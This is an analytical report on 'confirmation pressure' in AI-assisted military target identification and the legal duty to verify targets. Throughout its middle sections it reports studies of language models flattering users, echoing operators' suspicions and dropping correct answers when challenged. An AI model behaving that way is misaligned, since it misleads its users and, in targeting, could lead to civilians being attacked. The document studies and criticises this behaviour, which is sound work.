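# Confirmation pressure in AI-assisted target identification and the legal duty to verify targets

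## The duty to verify targets and the AI tools used to find them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery, intercepted communications and personal records for people and objects they might attack. The law of armed conflict (the rules on how parties may fight a war, also called international humanitarian law) requires those in charge to check that a target is lawful before attacking it. That check protects civilians only if it can lead to a target being rejected. If the software tends to return answers that fit what its user already suspects, the user tends to accept those answers, and commanders want more targets, reviewers may check every target without rejecting any. In this report, "confirmation pressure" means this combined pressure to approve targets. It is a working label, not a legal term.

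### What Article 57 requires, and of whom

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the duty to verify targets. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before attacking, they must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object, that it has no special protection of the kind medical units have, and that nothing else in the treaty prohibits attacking it. The official text appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

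A military objective is a person or object that an armed force may lawfully attack. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Members of the enemy's armed forces may be attacked as combatants, while Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Because a civilian can lose this protection and later regain it, a record of what someone did months ago may do little to establish whether they may lawfully be attacked today.

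In wars against armed groups, forces often decide the legal question for a whole class at once. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) gives the example of treating all active members of a given group as lawful targets. Forces must then determine who belongs to the class, and AI tools are mostly used for this factual question.

Verification is separate from proportionality. Article 57 also requires planners to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to nearby civilians low, and to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Those rules presuppose a lawful target, so a commander can assess the risk to bystanders carefully and still kill the wrong man if nobody checked who he was.

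The duty continues after someone approves the target. Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. How far down the ranks the duty reaches is less settled. Some parties to the treaty declared that certain precautions apply only to commanders above a given level. The same speaker found no support for that limit in the text, and said the duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take the precaution. On that reading, an analyst who can send a file back for more evidence has part of the duty, and perhaps so does the officer who sets the score above which software flags a person as a possible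 target.

### States outside the treaty

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, so the treaty does not bind these three states. They are still bound by customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law, and which applies without any signature.

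Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, conclude that state practice has established a rule for both wars between states and civil wars that parties must take constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. They trace the principle to a 1907 Hague convention, which required a naval commander who had to fire without delay on military targets in an undefended port to take "all due measures" to limit the harm to the town. More specific duties, including the duty to verify targets, give content to the general rule. Wolf is slightly more cautious about the verification clause, calling it likely to be customary. The United States in any case accepts a duty to verify in its military manual.

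### What counts as feasible

The duty to verify targets extends only to what is "feasible", a word the drafters discussed at length. Wolf reports that it is usually defined as "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A 2021 post on urban attacks for the ICRC describes Article 57 as a balance between those considerations that negotiators reached through pragmatism and consensus, and says the balance is clearest in the word "feasible". Unlike the flat prohibition on deliberately bombing civilian buildings, which applies however great the military burden of sparing them, the duty to verify allows a commander to omit a possible check if the military burden is too great. The burdens Wolf lists are slower or later operations, extra resources, more danger to one's own troops, and a greater chance that the target gets away.

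Wolf goes further and treats a measure as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose a better set of indicators would halve a tool's mistakes but delay its use. If two in ten of the people the tool puts forward are civilians, halving the mistakes spares one person in every ten. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, it spares one in two hundred, which may not justify the same delay. Making this comparison requires knowing how often the tool is wrong.

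The formula may be too simple. The accepted definition only makes both kinds of consideration relevant. It gives no measure for weighing a civilian's life against an hour's delay, and it does not obviously excuse a force from a practicable check whose disadvantages slightly outweigh its benefits. Queguiner, writing on the same rules, grants that their wording is flexible because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable, but still regards them as clear standards of conduct.

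A more concrete account of the duty comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the tribunal's prosecutor set up a committee to advise whether the bombing called for a criminal investigation. Critics alleged, among other things, that NATO aircraft flew so high to avoid air defences that crews could not properly tell military from civilian objects. In its 2000 *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee called the obligation to do everything feasible to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said that a commander must set up an effective intelligence system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly during operations. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to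 use and how.

If a tool identifies targets better than the staff can without it, the phrase about technical means supports using it. The word "effective" counts against an intelligence system that approves whatever anyone feeds into it, because such a system does not evaluate the information. The committee also wrote that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. A force could cite this to defend a tool with a good average record, provided it had documented the tool's results.

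The report has limited authority because it is advice to a prosecutor rather than a court judgment, and it relies on documents alone. It also addresses a criminal offence that requires intention or recklessness, and a force can breach Article 57 through conduct that falls well short of that offence.

### Cases of doubt

Verification often produces conflicting evidence. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects, covering only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that these are not being used to contribute to military action. The article creates no presumption for sites without a normal civilian use.

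Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating the answer as a single threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". In their view, such a threshold reflects neither how forces select targets nor the balance in the law. Software that shows a probability beside each name still makes a single threshold hard to avoid, because someone has to choose the number above which a name goes forward.

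The United States long denied that any such presumption existed. From 2015, the Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's legal guidance for its personnel, stated that in customary law "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". A critical post in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy quotes the passage. Even the old text ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

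In July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its position and now requires attackers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the department explains that the revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Another post in the institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series quotes the new wording, which requires decisions about targets to rest on good faith and available information and to be consistent with the duty to take those precautions. In its announcement, the department added that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. There is a separate dispute over whether speed changes which precautions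 are feasible.

The treaty rule and the American rule are vulnerable to confirmation pressure in the same way. A confident answer from a machine can remove a person's doubt without adding any evidence. If the tool only restates the operator's own suspicion more firmly, the presumption of civilian status no longer applies.

### Decision-support systems and the targeting cycle

A decision-support system is software that proposes or describes targets or actions while a human decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort its functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommending a course of action.

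Armed forces have used simple decision support systems for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. These programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and people often struggle to understand how they produce their outputs. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human's role in the decision, which is disputed.

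An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference between these weapons and decision-support systems in how errors lead to harm. A misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a strike, while one by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person acts on the output.

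That person is the safeguard. Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) cites the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few evident signs that the law of armed conflict presupposes a human decision-maker. If the human approves everything, the two technologies differ by little more than a keystroke.

Decision-support systems can also be used at several points in the targeting process, whereas autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine, including American, NATO and Australian manuals, into a targeting cycle of four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Second, staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Third, forces carry out the mission by finding and striking the target. Fourth, analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap,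 and the process can return to earlier ones.

A nomination, meaning a person or object that a human or a tool puts forward as a possible target, goes through several steps before an attack, and someone could stop it at each one. For example, a system that searches intercepts and imagery produces a name. An operator, the person who queries the tool or reviews what it proposes, looks at the file and perhaps asks another tool for background. Staff check the file against the legal criteria, a step that doctrine calls target validation, and a commander approves the target for the list. Later, perhaps much later, software may report where the person is and estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. Then a crew carries out the strike.

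Wolf points out that established procedures typically assume that soldiers judge a target when they encounter it. With a tool that works from records, someone can be judged a lawful target well before anyone knows where he is, and finding him is a separate step with its own errors. NATO made an error in locating a target on 7 May 1999, when it mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a different building and bombed it, killing three people.

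### Image classifiers, scoring systems and language models

The software in this cycle falls roughly into three kinds, and a "no" looks different in each.

An image classifier sorts objects in drone or satellite pictures into categories such as vehicle, launcher or building. The operator sees a label, often with a confidence figure, and can usually compare it with the picture. If the label names something that makes the object a military objective, such as a rocket launcher, that comparison addresses the central question of the legal test. Systems that classify people by gait or behaviour provide a weaker basis for that judgment. Greipl warns that they may mistake a civilian for a threat because he walks differently or uses an assistive device. When a classifier finds no match, it adds no label, so an operator who reviews labels sees only the positive identifications.

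Scoring systems assess people, mostly using data about them. They rely on proxy features, which correlate with being a lawful target but do not make someone a lawful target. A uniform is the classic example. Soldiers can lawfully be attacked because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is good evidence that they do. Members of armed groups often don't wear uniforms, so a scoring system combines many weaker signs. Media reports about Israel's war in Gaza mention signs such as frequent changes of phone or address and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

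Wolf illustrates the calculation with ten such signs. Someone who shows all ten might have a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the armed group. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which sign is missing, and with eight it might be 70 per cent. A sign that points the other way can reduce it to almost zero.

Somebody must then choose a cut-off. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who match the profile completely are members, but only half of all members match it completely, so a force that insists on a full match misses the other half. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it finds more members but also produces more false positives, civilians whom it wrongly classes as military objectives. The operator never sees people who fall below the cut-off.

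A low error rate among civilians can be misleading because civilians vastly outnumber fighters. In a population of 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 belong to the group, a system that flags 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of civilians will flag 900 members and 990 civilians. More than half of its nominations are wrong, so a reviewer who confirms nearly all of them will mostly be confirming errors.

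Language models are the newest of these tools. Blanchard and Bruun cite press reporting from March 2025 that the Israeli military was creating a tool similar to ChatGPT from a vast collection of surveillance data on Palestinians. In a targeting platform, such a model can summarise a file, list a person's links to an armed group, or draft the description that a commander reads before approving a strike. Its error rate is hard to establish because its output is prose, with no fixed categories or cut-off, and varies with the wording of the question. Any conclusion that a person is not a valid target also has to be written out in the answer, even if the user asked only for the evidence in favour.

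### Three competing views

One view is that decision-support systems help verification because they draw on more information than any staff could read, and that wrongful strikes come from failures in the people and procedures around them. Wolf notes that Israel has argued along these lines, saying that critics should look at the wider process, in which its forces verify targets as they would without AI. Another view is that the tools weaken verification even with a human in charge. Greipl argues in her piece for the Lieber Institute that a misclassification is likely to go unnoticed when it matches what the decision-maker already assumes. Wolf defends a third view, that the duty to verify extends beyond the operator to the tool itself, including the features it uses and the cut-off someone sets for it.

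## How a tool and its operator come to confirm each other

An AI tool helps verify a target only if its answer adds something to what the operator already believed. Similarly, when two analysts reach the same conclusion about a file, their agreement is good evidence if the second read it alone, but very weak evidence if he asked the first what to think before opening it, even though both have signed the file.

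Three tendencies can make a tool's agreement with its operator weaker evidence than it looks. Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's view even when that view is wrong. Governments already discuss automation bias as a military problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* cites references to it in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and in the draft text of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. Each tendency does some harm alone, but they do more together because each hides errors that another has introduced.

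### From a suspicion to a database entry

In a hypothetical case, an analyst suspects that a man who repairs phones in a market town carries messages for an armed group. The analyst asks a language model connected to the intelligence database to summarise the man's links to the group.

The operator's question already favours one answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a positive test strategy, in which people test a hunch by looking for what they would expect to find if it were right. This is often sensible, especially when the thing they are looking for is rare, but it misleads them when the same evidence would turn up even if the hunch were wrong. A courier's phone records would show calls with members of the group, but so would those of the man who repairs their phones. The paper also cites work by Leung and Urminsky in which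 people searched the internet for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have served them better, and did not notice that they had slanted the results.

The model returns five calls to a customer who is a known member of the group and two visits to a street where the group keeps weapons. These details are true, but the summary leaves out several hundred calls to other customers because nobody asked about them. The analyst now reads the summary as a second opinion. The officer above him sees that the analyst and the system agree, and she approves the file.

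The database then lists the repairman as a courier. A month later, another analyst looks at the repairman's cousin, who calls him twice a week, and the system reports regular contact with a confirmed courier. The first mistake has become a proxy feature in the cousin's file, and nothing there shows that the courier label began as a hunch.

Nobody in this story has to reason badly. Batista and Griffiths show as much with a model of an ideal reasoner, who revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. He starts from some evidence d₀, settles on a hypothesis h\*, and tells a chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and draws its next example from the world. Over many rounds the reasoner's belief then converges on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses he considers. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from p(d | h\*),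 the examples one would expect if h\* were true. The reasoner takes each example for independent evidence and becomes surer of h\* every time. But averaged over the hypotheses he might have started with, his expected belief after the exchange is the same as before it:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A roomful of such people would grow more confident and, as a group, get no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 members of the public, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Over three rounds, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their current guess, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 feels closer to the answer without having learned anything.

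When the sequences came from a random list, regardless of their guess, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With the normal GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent did, about the same as the 8.4 per cent among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale with the normal chatbot and fell by 57 points with the random list. Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to praise them, 11.8 per cent found the rule, slightly more than with the normal chatbot, although the difference could be chance.

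The fall in confidence matters for targeting because the presumption of civilian status applies when there is doubt. Participants who saw the random list became doubtful, as they should have, while those who used the normal chatbot mostly did not. It is uncertain how far this applies to intelligence staff. The puzzle took about five minutes, participants had nothing at stake, and more people in the random-list group than in any other left before giving a final rating. Analysts also have colleagues and other sources. But the experiment shows that a tool can mislead its user even when every item it supplies is accurate, so checking a summary for false statements would not catch the problem.

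### A worked example of an echoing tool

In this invented example, a staff submits 100 nominations to a tool. Seventy are military objectives and 30 are civilians whom the staff has misjudged.

Suppose first that the tool assesses each file independently. It confirms 63 of the 70 military nominations (90 per cent) and 3 of the 30 civilian ones (10 per cent). The probability that a confirmed nomination is military is therefore 63 in 66, or 95 per cent.

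Now suppose that the tool simply repeats the operator's judgement in a random half of cases. The operator nominated all 100, so repeating that judgement always produces a "yes". Of the 70 military nominations, the tool confirms 35 by repeating the operator's judgement and 31.5 by assessing them, for a total of 66.5. Of the 30 civilians, it confirms 15 by repetition and 1.5 by assessment, for a total of 16.5. The probability that a confirmed nomination is military is now 66.5 in 83, or 80 per cent. An operator who still believes that the tool is independent expects about one in 22 confirmed nominations to be wrong, but the actual rate is one in five.

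The operator should take a rejection from the echoing tool as seriously as one from an independent tool, but he will see only half as many. The independent tool rejects 34 nominations, of which 27 (79 per cent) are civilians. The echoing tool rejects 17, of which 13.5 (also 79 per cent) are civilians. The share is the same because echoing never produces a rejection, so every rejection comes from a case that the tool did assess.

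| Share of answers that echo | Military nominations confirmed | Civilians confirmed | Chance that a confirmed nomination is military | Rejections | Chance that a rejected nomination is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63 | 3 | 95% | 34 | 79% |
| 25% | 64.75 | 9.75 | 87% | 25.5 | 79% |
| 50% | 66.5 | 16.5 | 80% | 17 | 79% |
| 75% | 68.25 | 23.25 | 75% | 8.5 | 79% |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 | none to judge |

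In the last row the tool has no effect. Seventy per cent of its confirmations are right because 70 per cent of the nominations were right before it checked them.

Echoing can also make a tool look better. If the force tests it only on known military objectives, the half-echoing tool confirms 95 per cent of them and the independent one 90 per cent. If the force measures agreement with experienced analysts, the half-echoing tool scores 83 per cent and the independent one 66 per cent. A test reveals the damage only if it includes civilians whom an analyst has wrongly nominated.

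Asking twice makes the operator's overconfidence worse. If he submits each file to the half-echoing tool twice, and we assume in the tool's favour that its errors are unrelated, two confirmations raise the probability to 87 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for an independent tool. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a similar model, in which each reply has probability π of being sycophantic rather than impartial. The user reasons perfectly except that she takes every reply to be impartial, and she can still become almost certain of something false.

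Assuming that the tool echoes at random is a simplification. A real tool probably echoes more on thin or ambiguous files, where an independent answer would be most useful.

### Agreement without a language model

A tool can come to agree with its operator in at least four ways, and only one of them requires a language model.

Sycophancy occurs when a language model trained on human approval fits its answers to views in the user's message. The same file can therefore produce one answer when the operator's message reveals his view and another when he words the question neutrally.

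Search produces agreement between tool and operator more simply, by returning only what the operator asked for. A query for contacts between a man and an armed group returns those contacts, whether the tool is a keyword search, a program that maps phone networks or a filter on a map. Language models in targeting platforms may have the same problem, because they often write their summaries from search results.

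An image classifier or scoring system trained on a force's own past nominations learns to reproduce the judgments behind them, including the mistaken ones. Suppose analysts in one district have repeatedly mistaken taxi drivers for couriers, because both make many short trips and many short calls. The classifier will flag taxi drivers, and an analyst who has picked up the same habit from his colleagues will find its results convincing. This isn't sycophancy in the strict sense, because the analyst never gave the software his opinion, and rewording the question would change nothing. But it still undermines the arithmetic above. The staff have already misjudged the 30 civilians in the example, so a tool that learned from the staff will probably misjudge far more than 10 per cent of them, even if it wrongly flags only 10 per cent of civilians in general.

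The fourth route is through the interface, and it can exist in any kind of software. The screen may have "approve" already selected. A nomination may go forward unless someone objects within a set time, or the form may require written reasons for a rejection but not for an approval. Even if the tool's answer is independent, the human approval that follows carries little information, because it is what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

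An organisation can strengthen this mutual confirmation by choosing the tools its staff like. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, raises this worry about policing, where companies now sell software that summarises case files and suggests leads. He expects investigators to rely more on tools that affirm their suspicions, so that agreeable products gain users and draw still more reliance. This is a prediction about police, and nobody has shown it for armed forces. He also reports that Axon's tool for drafting police reports is designed not to track which parts officers have edited, so an auditor cannot reconstruct how often it was wrong. A targeting system would be similarly hard to audit if it did not record what the operator believed before seeing its answer, because nobody could estimate how often the answer merely repeated that belief.

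### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and the result is called a base model. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the base model.

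Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described). In the idealised case, the trained model produces an answer y to a prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the base model's probability of giving that answer, r is the reward score, and β measures how hard the developers push for reward. Agreement with a false claim becomes more common whenever agreeing answers earn a higher average of the exponential term than correcting answers do. When β is small, this amounts to asking whether agreeing answers have the higher average score.

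In a hypothetical example, a base model endorses a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, which raises the rate to 54 per cent. With β at 2, the rate rises to 76 per cent.

The change also depends on how undecided the base model was. If it almost never endorses a given falsehood, there is little to amplify, so agreement grows most on questions where the base model could have given either answer. Whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, judged from phone records and travel, is probably such a question.

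Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and had the models score them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had an assistant write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. Whether optimising for reward produces sycophancy therefore depends on what the raters rewarded.

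The reason raters would reward agreement is less certain. Some may find an agreeing answer kinder, while others may share the user's mistake and so think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worst when the person who writes the question also rates the answers. If they are right, an armed force that trained its model on its analysts' ratings of replies to their own queries would be creating the conditions in which the problem is worst.

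Preference training is only part of the explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model moved towards a claim that someone had put in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Even a sentence that endorsed nothing, such as "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as far as the professor's statement did. An analyst who asks "is this man a courier?" may therefore be steering the tool with the word "courier" alone. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from assessing a file, so these results are only a reason to suspect the same effect in target identification. If the effect does occur there, a developer who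 cleaned up the preference data would still have a model that leans towards confirming the nomination it is given.

Yao and colleagues found that later training added a tendency to abandon answers when challenged in conversation. They let each model answer correctly and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answer. Models that had been through the later training dropped it more than half the time when they had only slightly favoured it, and between 6 and 52 per cent of the time when they had favoured it most strongly. If the user named another answer instead, these models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same suggestion came with the original question.

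A tool that shifts its answers towards its operator's view can mislead a sceptical reviewer as well as a credulous one. If an officer objects that a building looks like a school, the tool may withdraw a correct identification of it as a barracks. If the tool changes its answer after almost any objection, the change gives her no evidence about what the building is.

### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

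Batista and Griffiths cite an earlier study, published in 2025 by Wang and colleagues, in which the simple statement "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models with no opinion attached, a correct opinion, or a wrong one. Models of every size did best with the correct opinion and worst with the wrong one. The most harmful phrasing presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this cut accuracy to 28 per cent, 29 points below the result without an opinion. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Accuracy changed little further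 when users claimed expertise, claimed authority over the model or pressured it.

These results suggest that a senior officer's rank has little influence on the software. Phrasing is a greater problem for a headquarters, because intelligence staffs habitually write "we assess that", which is close to the phrasing that did the most damage. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

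The newest models look better on some tests, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows why those results call for caution. Parikh asked 106 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5, about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with one that sought agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, agreed 4 points more often when the user sought agreement, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Anthropic's Claude models went from 7 points more to 39 points less.

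Parikh then changed the wording to "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna, which agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?", agreed 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on an option. Parikh concludes that the newer models respond to the form of the sentence, since both versions reveal the same preference. None of these questions has a correct answer, so his study measures agreement, not error. Still, a target nomination resembles "I've settled on Luna" much more than it resembles "right?", so a force that tested a model only with questions ending in "right?" could wrongly conclude that the model was sceptical.

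His results also complicate the worked example, in which every "no" came from a real assessment. If a model reacts against certain phrasings, some of its "no" answers will result from the phrasing and be less informative.

A low rate of changed answers can also hide how much suggestions influence a model. Yao and colleagues distinguish how far a suggestion moves a model from how strongly the model favoured its own answer beforehand. The answer changes only if the suggestion's effect is larger than that initial preference. In their tests, later training made the preference two to twenty times stronger, so the finished assistants often changed their answers less than the base models, even though the suggestion moved them just as far. A stronger preference also makes wrong answers harder to change, so a tool that keeps its identification when the operator suggests another may simply be overconfident.

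### What is known about military models

These figures all come from commercial or openly available models that answered exam questions, trivia, number puzzles or questions about cats. No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in a model that an armed force uses to find or verify targets. Results from commercial models cannot substitute for that measurement, because models with similar training differ so much. When a user named a different answer in conversation, one of the finished assistants that Yao and colleagues tested changed its answer on every question where it had been firmest, and another did so on about a quarter of such questions. A military version of a commercial model, trained further on classified material, could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

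The best-known military analysis, Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), is theoretical. It examines sycophancy in decision-support systems for targeting and planning. Kwik expects a sycophantic tool to aggravate its users' existing biases in the short term and to lead the organisation to trust the tool too much in the long term. He also discusses remedies in design and user training, which are relevant to the design requirements that follow from the duty to verify.

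*New publication: “Digital yes-men”* (2025), an announcement from the Asser Institute, where Kwik works, gives an example of the short-term harm. An officer's software reports that a military objective is clear of civilians, when the unwelcome truth is that a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. That error concerns harm to bystanders, not whether the target is lawful, but the same mechanism could as easily produce a false confirmation that the building is a command post.

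The worked example, in which echoing raised the tool's rate of agreement with the staff from 66 to 83 per cent, makes Kwik's long-term prediction plausible. People who trust their own judgment will tend to take such a rise as a sign that the tool is good, and may then give it more weight and check it less. No one has yet tracked a military unit for long enough to show that this happens.

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, published a similar warning about sycophantic AI, which Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" and attributed it to training methods and human feedback. It warned that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives,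 making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. Liu's report mentions no test of a Chinese military system. The warning is evidence that the concern extends beyond Western lawyers, but it does not establish how common the problem is.

Pressure within the organisation to approve targets is also better supported by testimony than by data. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, a former senior American military official describes how a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks of fighting, after which commanders demand more targets and ask how fast the staff can generate them. Under that pressure, a tool that rejects a sixth of nominations is easier to accept than one that rejects a third.

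The same report suggests why measurements are so scarce. An official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that the company had not validated its model as reliable for compiling target lists. The company also could not tell how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped to plan a raid into Venezuela in January 2026. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its own users. The developer can measure how often its model echoes a user, but it cannot see the queries that analysts write. The military can see those queries but has published no such measurement.

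## The view that AI tools help verification and that failures are human

People who defend decision-support systems point out that analysts and crews were confirming one another's mistakes long before they had language models. They compare the tools with the tired, hurried staff who verify targets without them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar defence from former American officials, who say that AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

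### Mistaken strikes without today's tools

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, a network of radars, computers and displays, tracked the plane accurately. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's recorded data showed the plane climbing.

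The mistake began when an operator queried the plane's identity signal on a separate device and received a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move the device's search area by hand and had left it on the airfield. He announced an F-14, and only one officer questioned the label, suggesting a commercial aircraft. Another crew member then reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. Three others supported the report, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. One explanation in the file is "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that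 do not fit.

Later writers disagree about whether Aegis correctly identified the civilian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that it did and that the crew rejected its output. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to the system.

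The investigation supports neither version fully. Aegis "performed as designed", but its designers had never offered it as a way to identify types of aircraft. A crew member supplied the F-14 label, and the crew entered it into the system, where it became what the regional commander called a "positive, authoritative identification". As defenders of the tools maintain, the crew overrode accurate altitude data, but they also trusted the label on the system.

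The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 involved a different failure. An American gunship fired on the hospital, a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed at least 42 people. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the US headquarters before the fighting, according to Defense One's *Kunduz Investigation Blames Aircrew, SOF Commander, Computers* (2015). The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the Press Herald reported that the crew had no access to it.

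US Central Command published a summary of the inquiry (CENTCOM 2016). The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. The investigators blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital.

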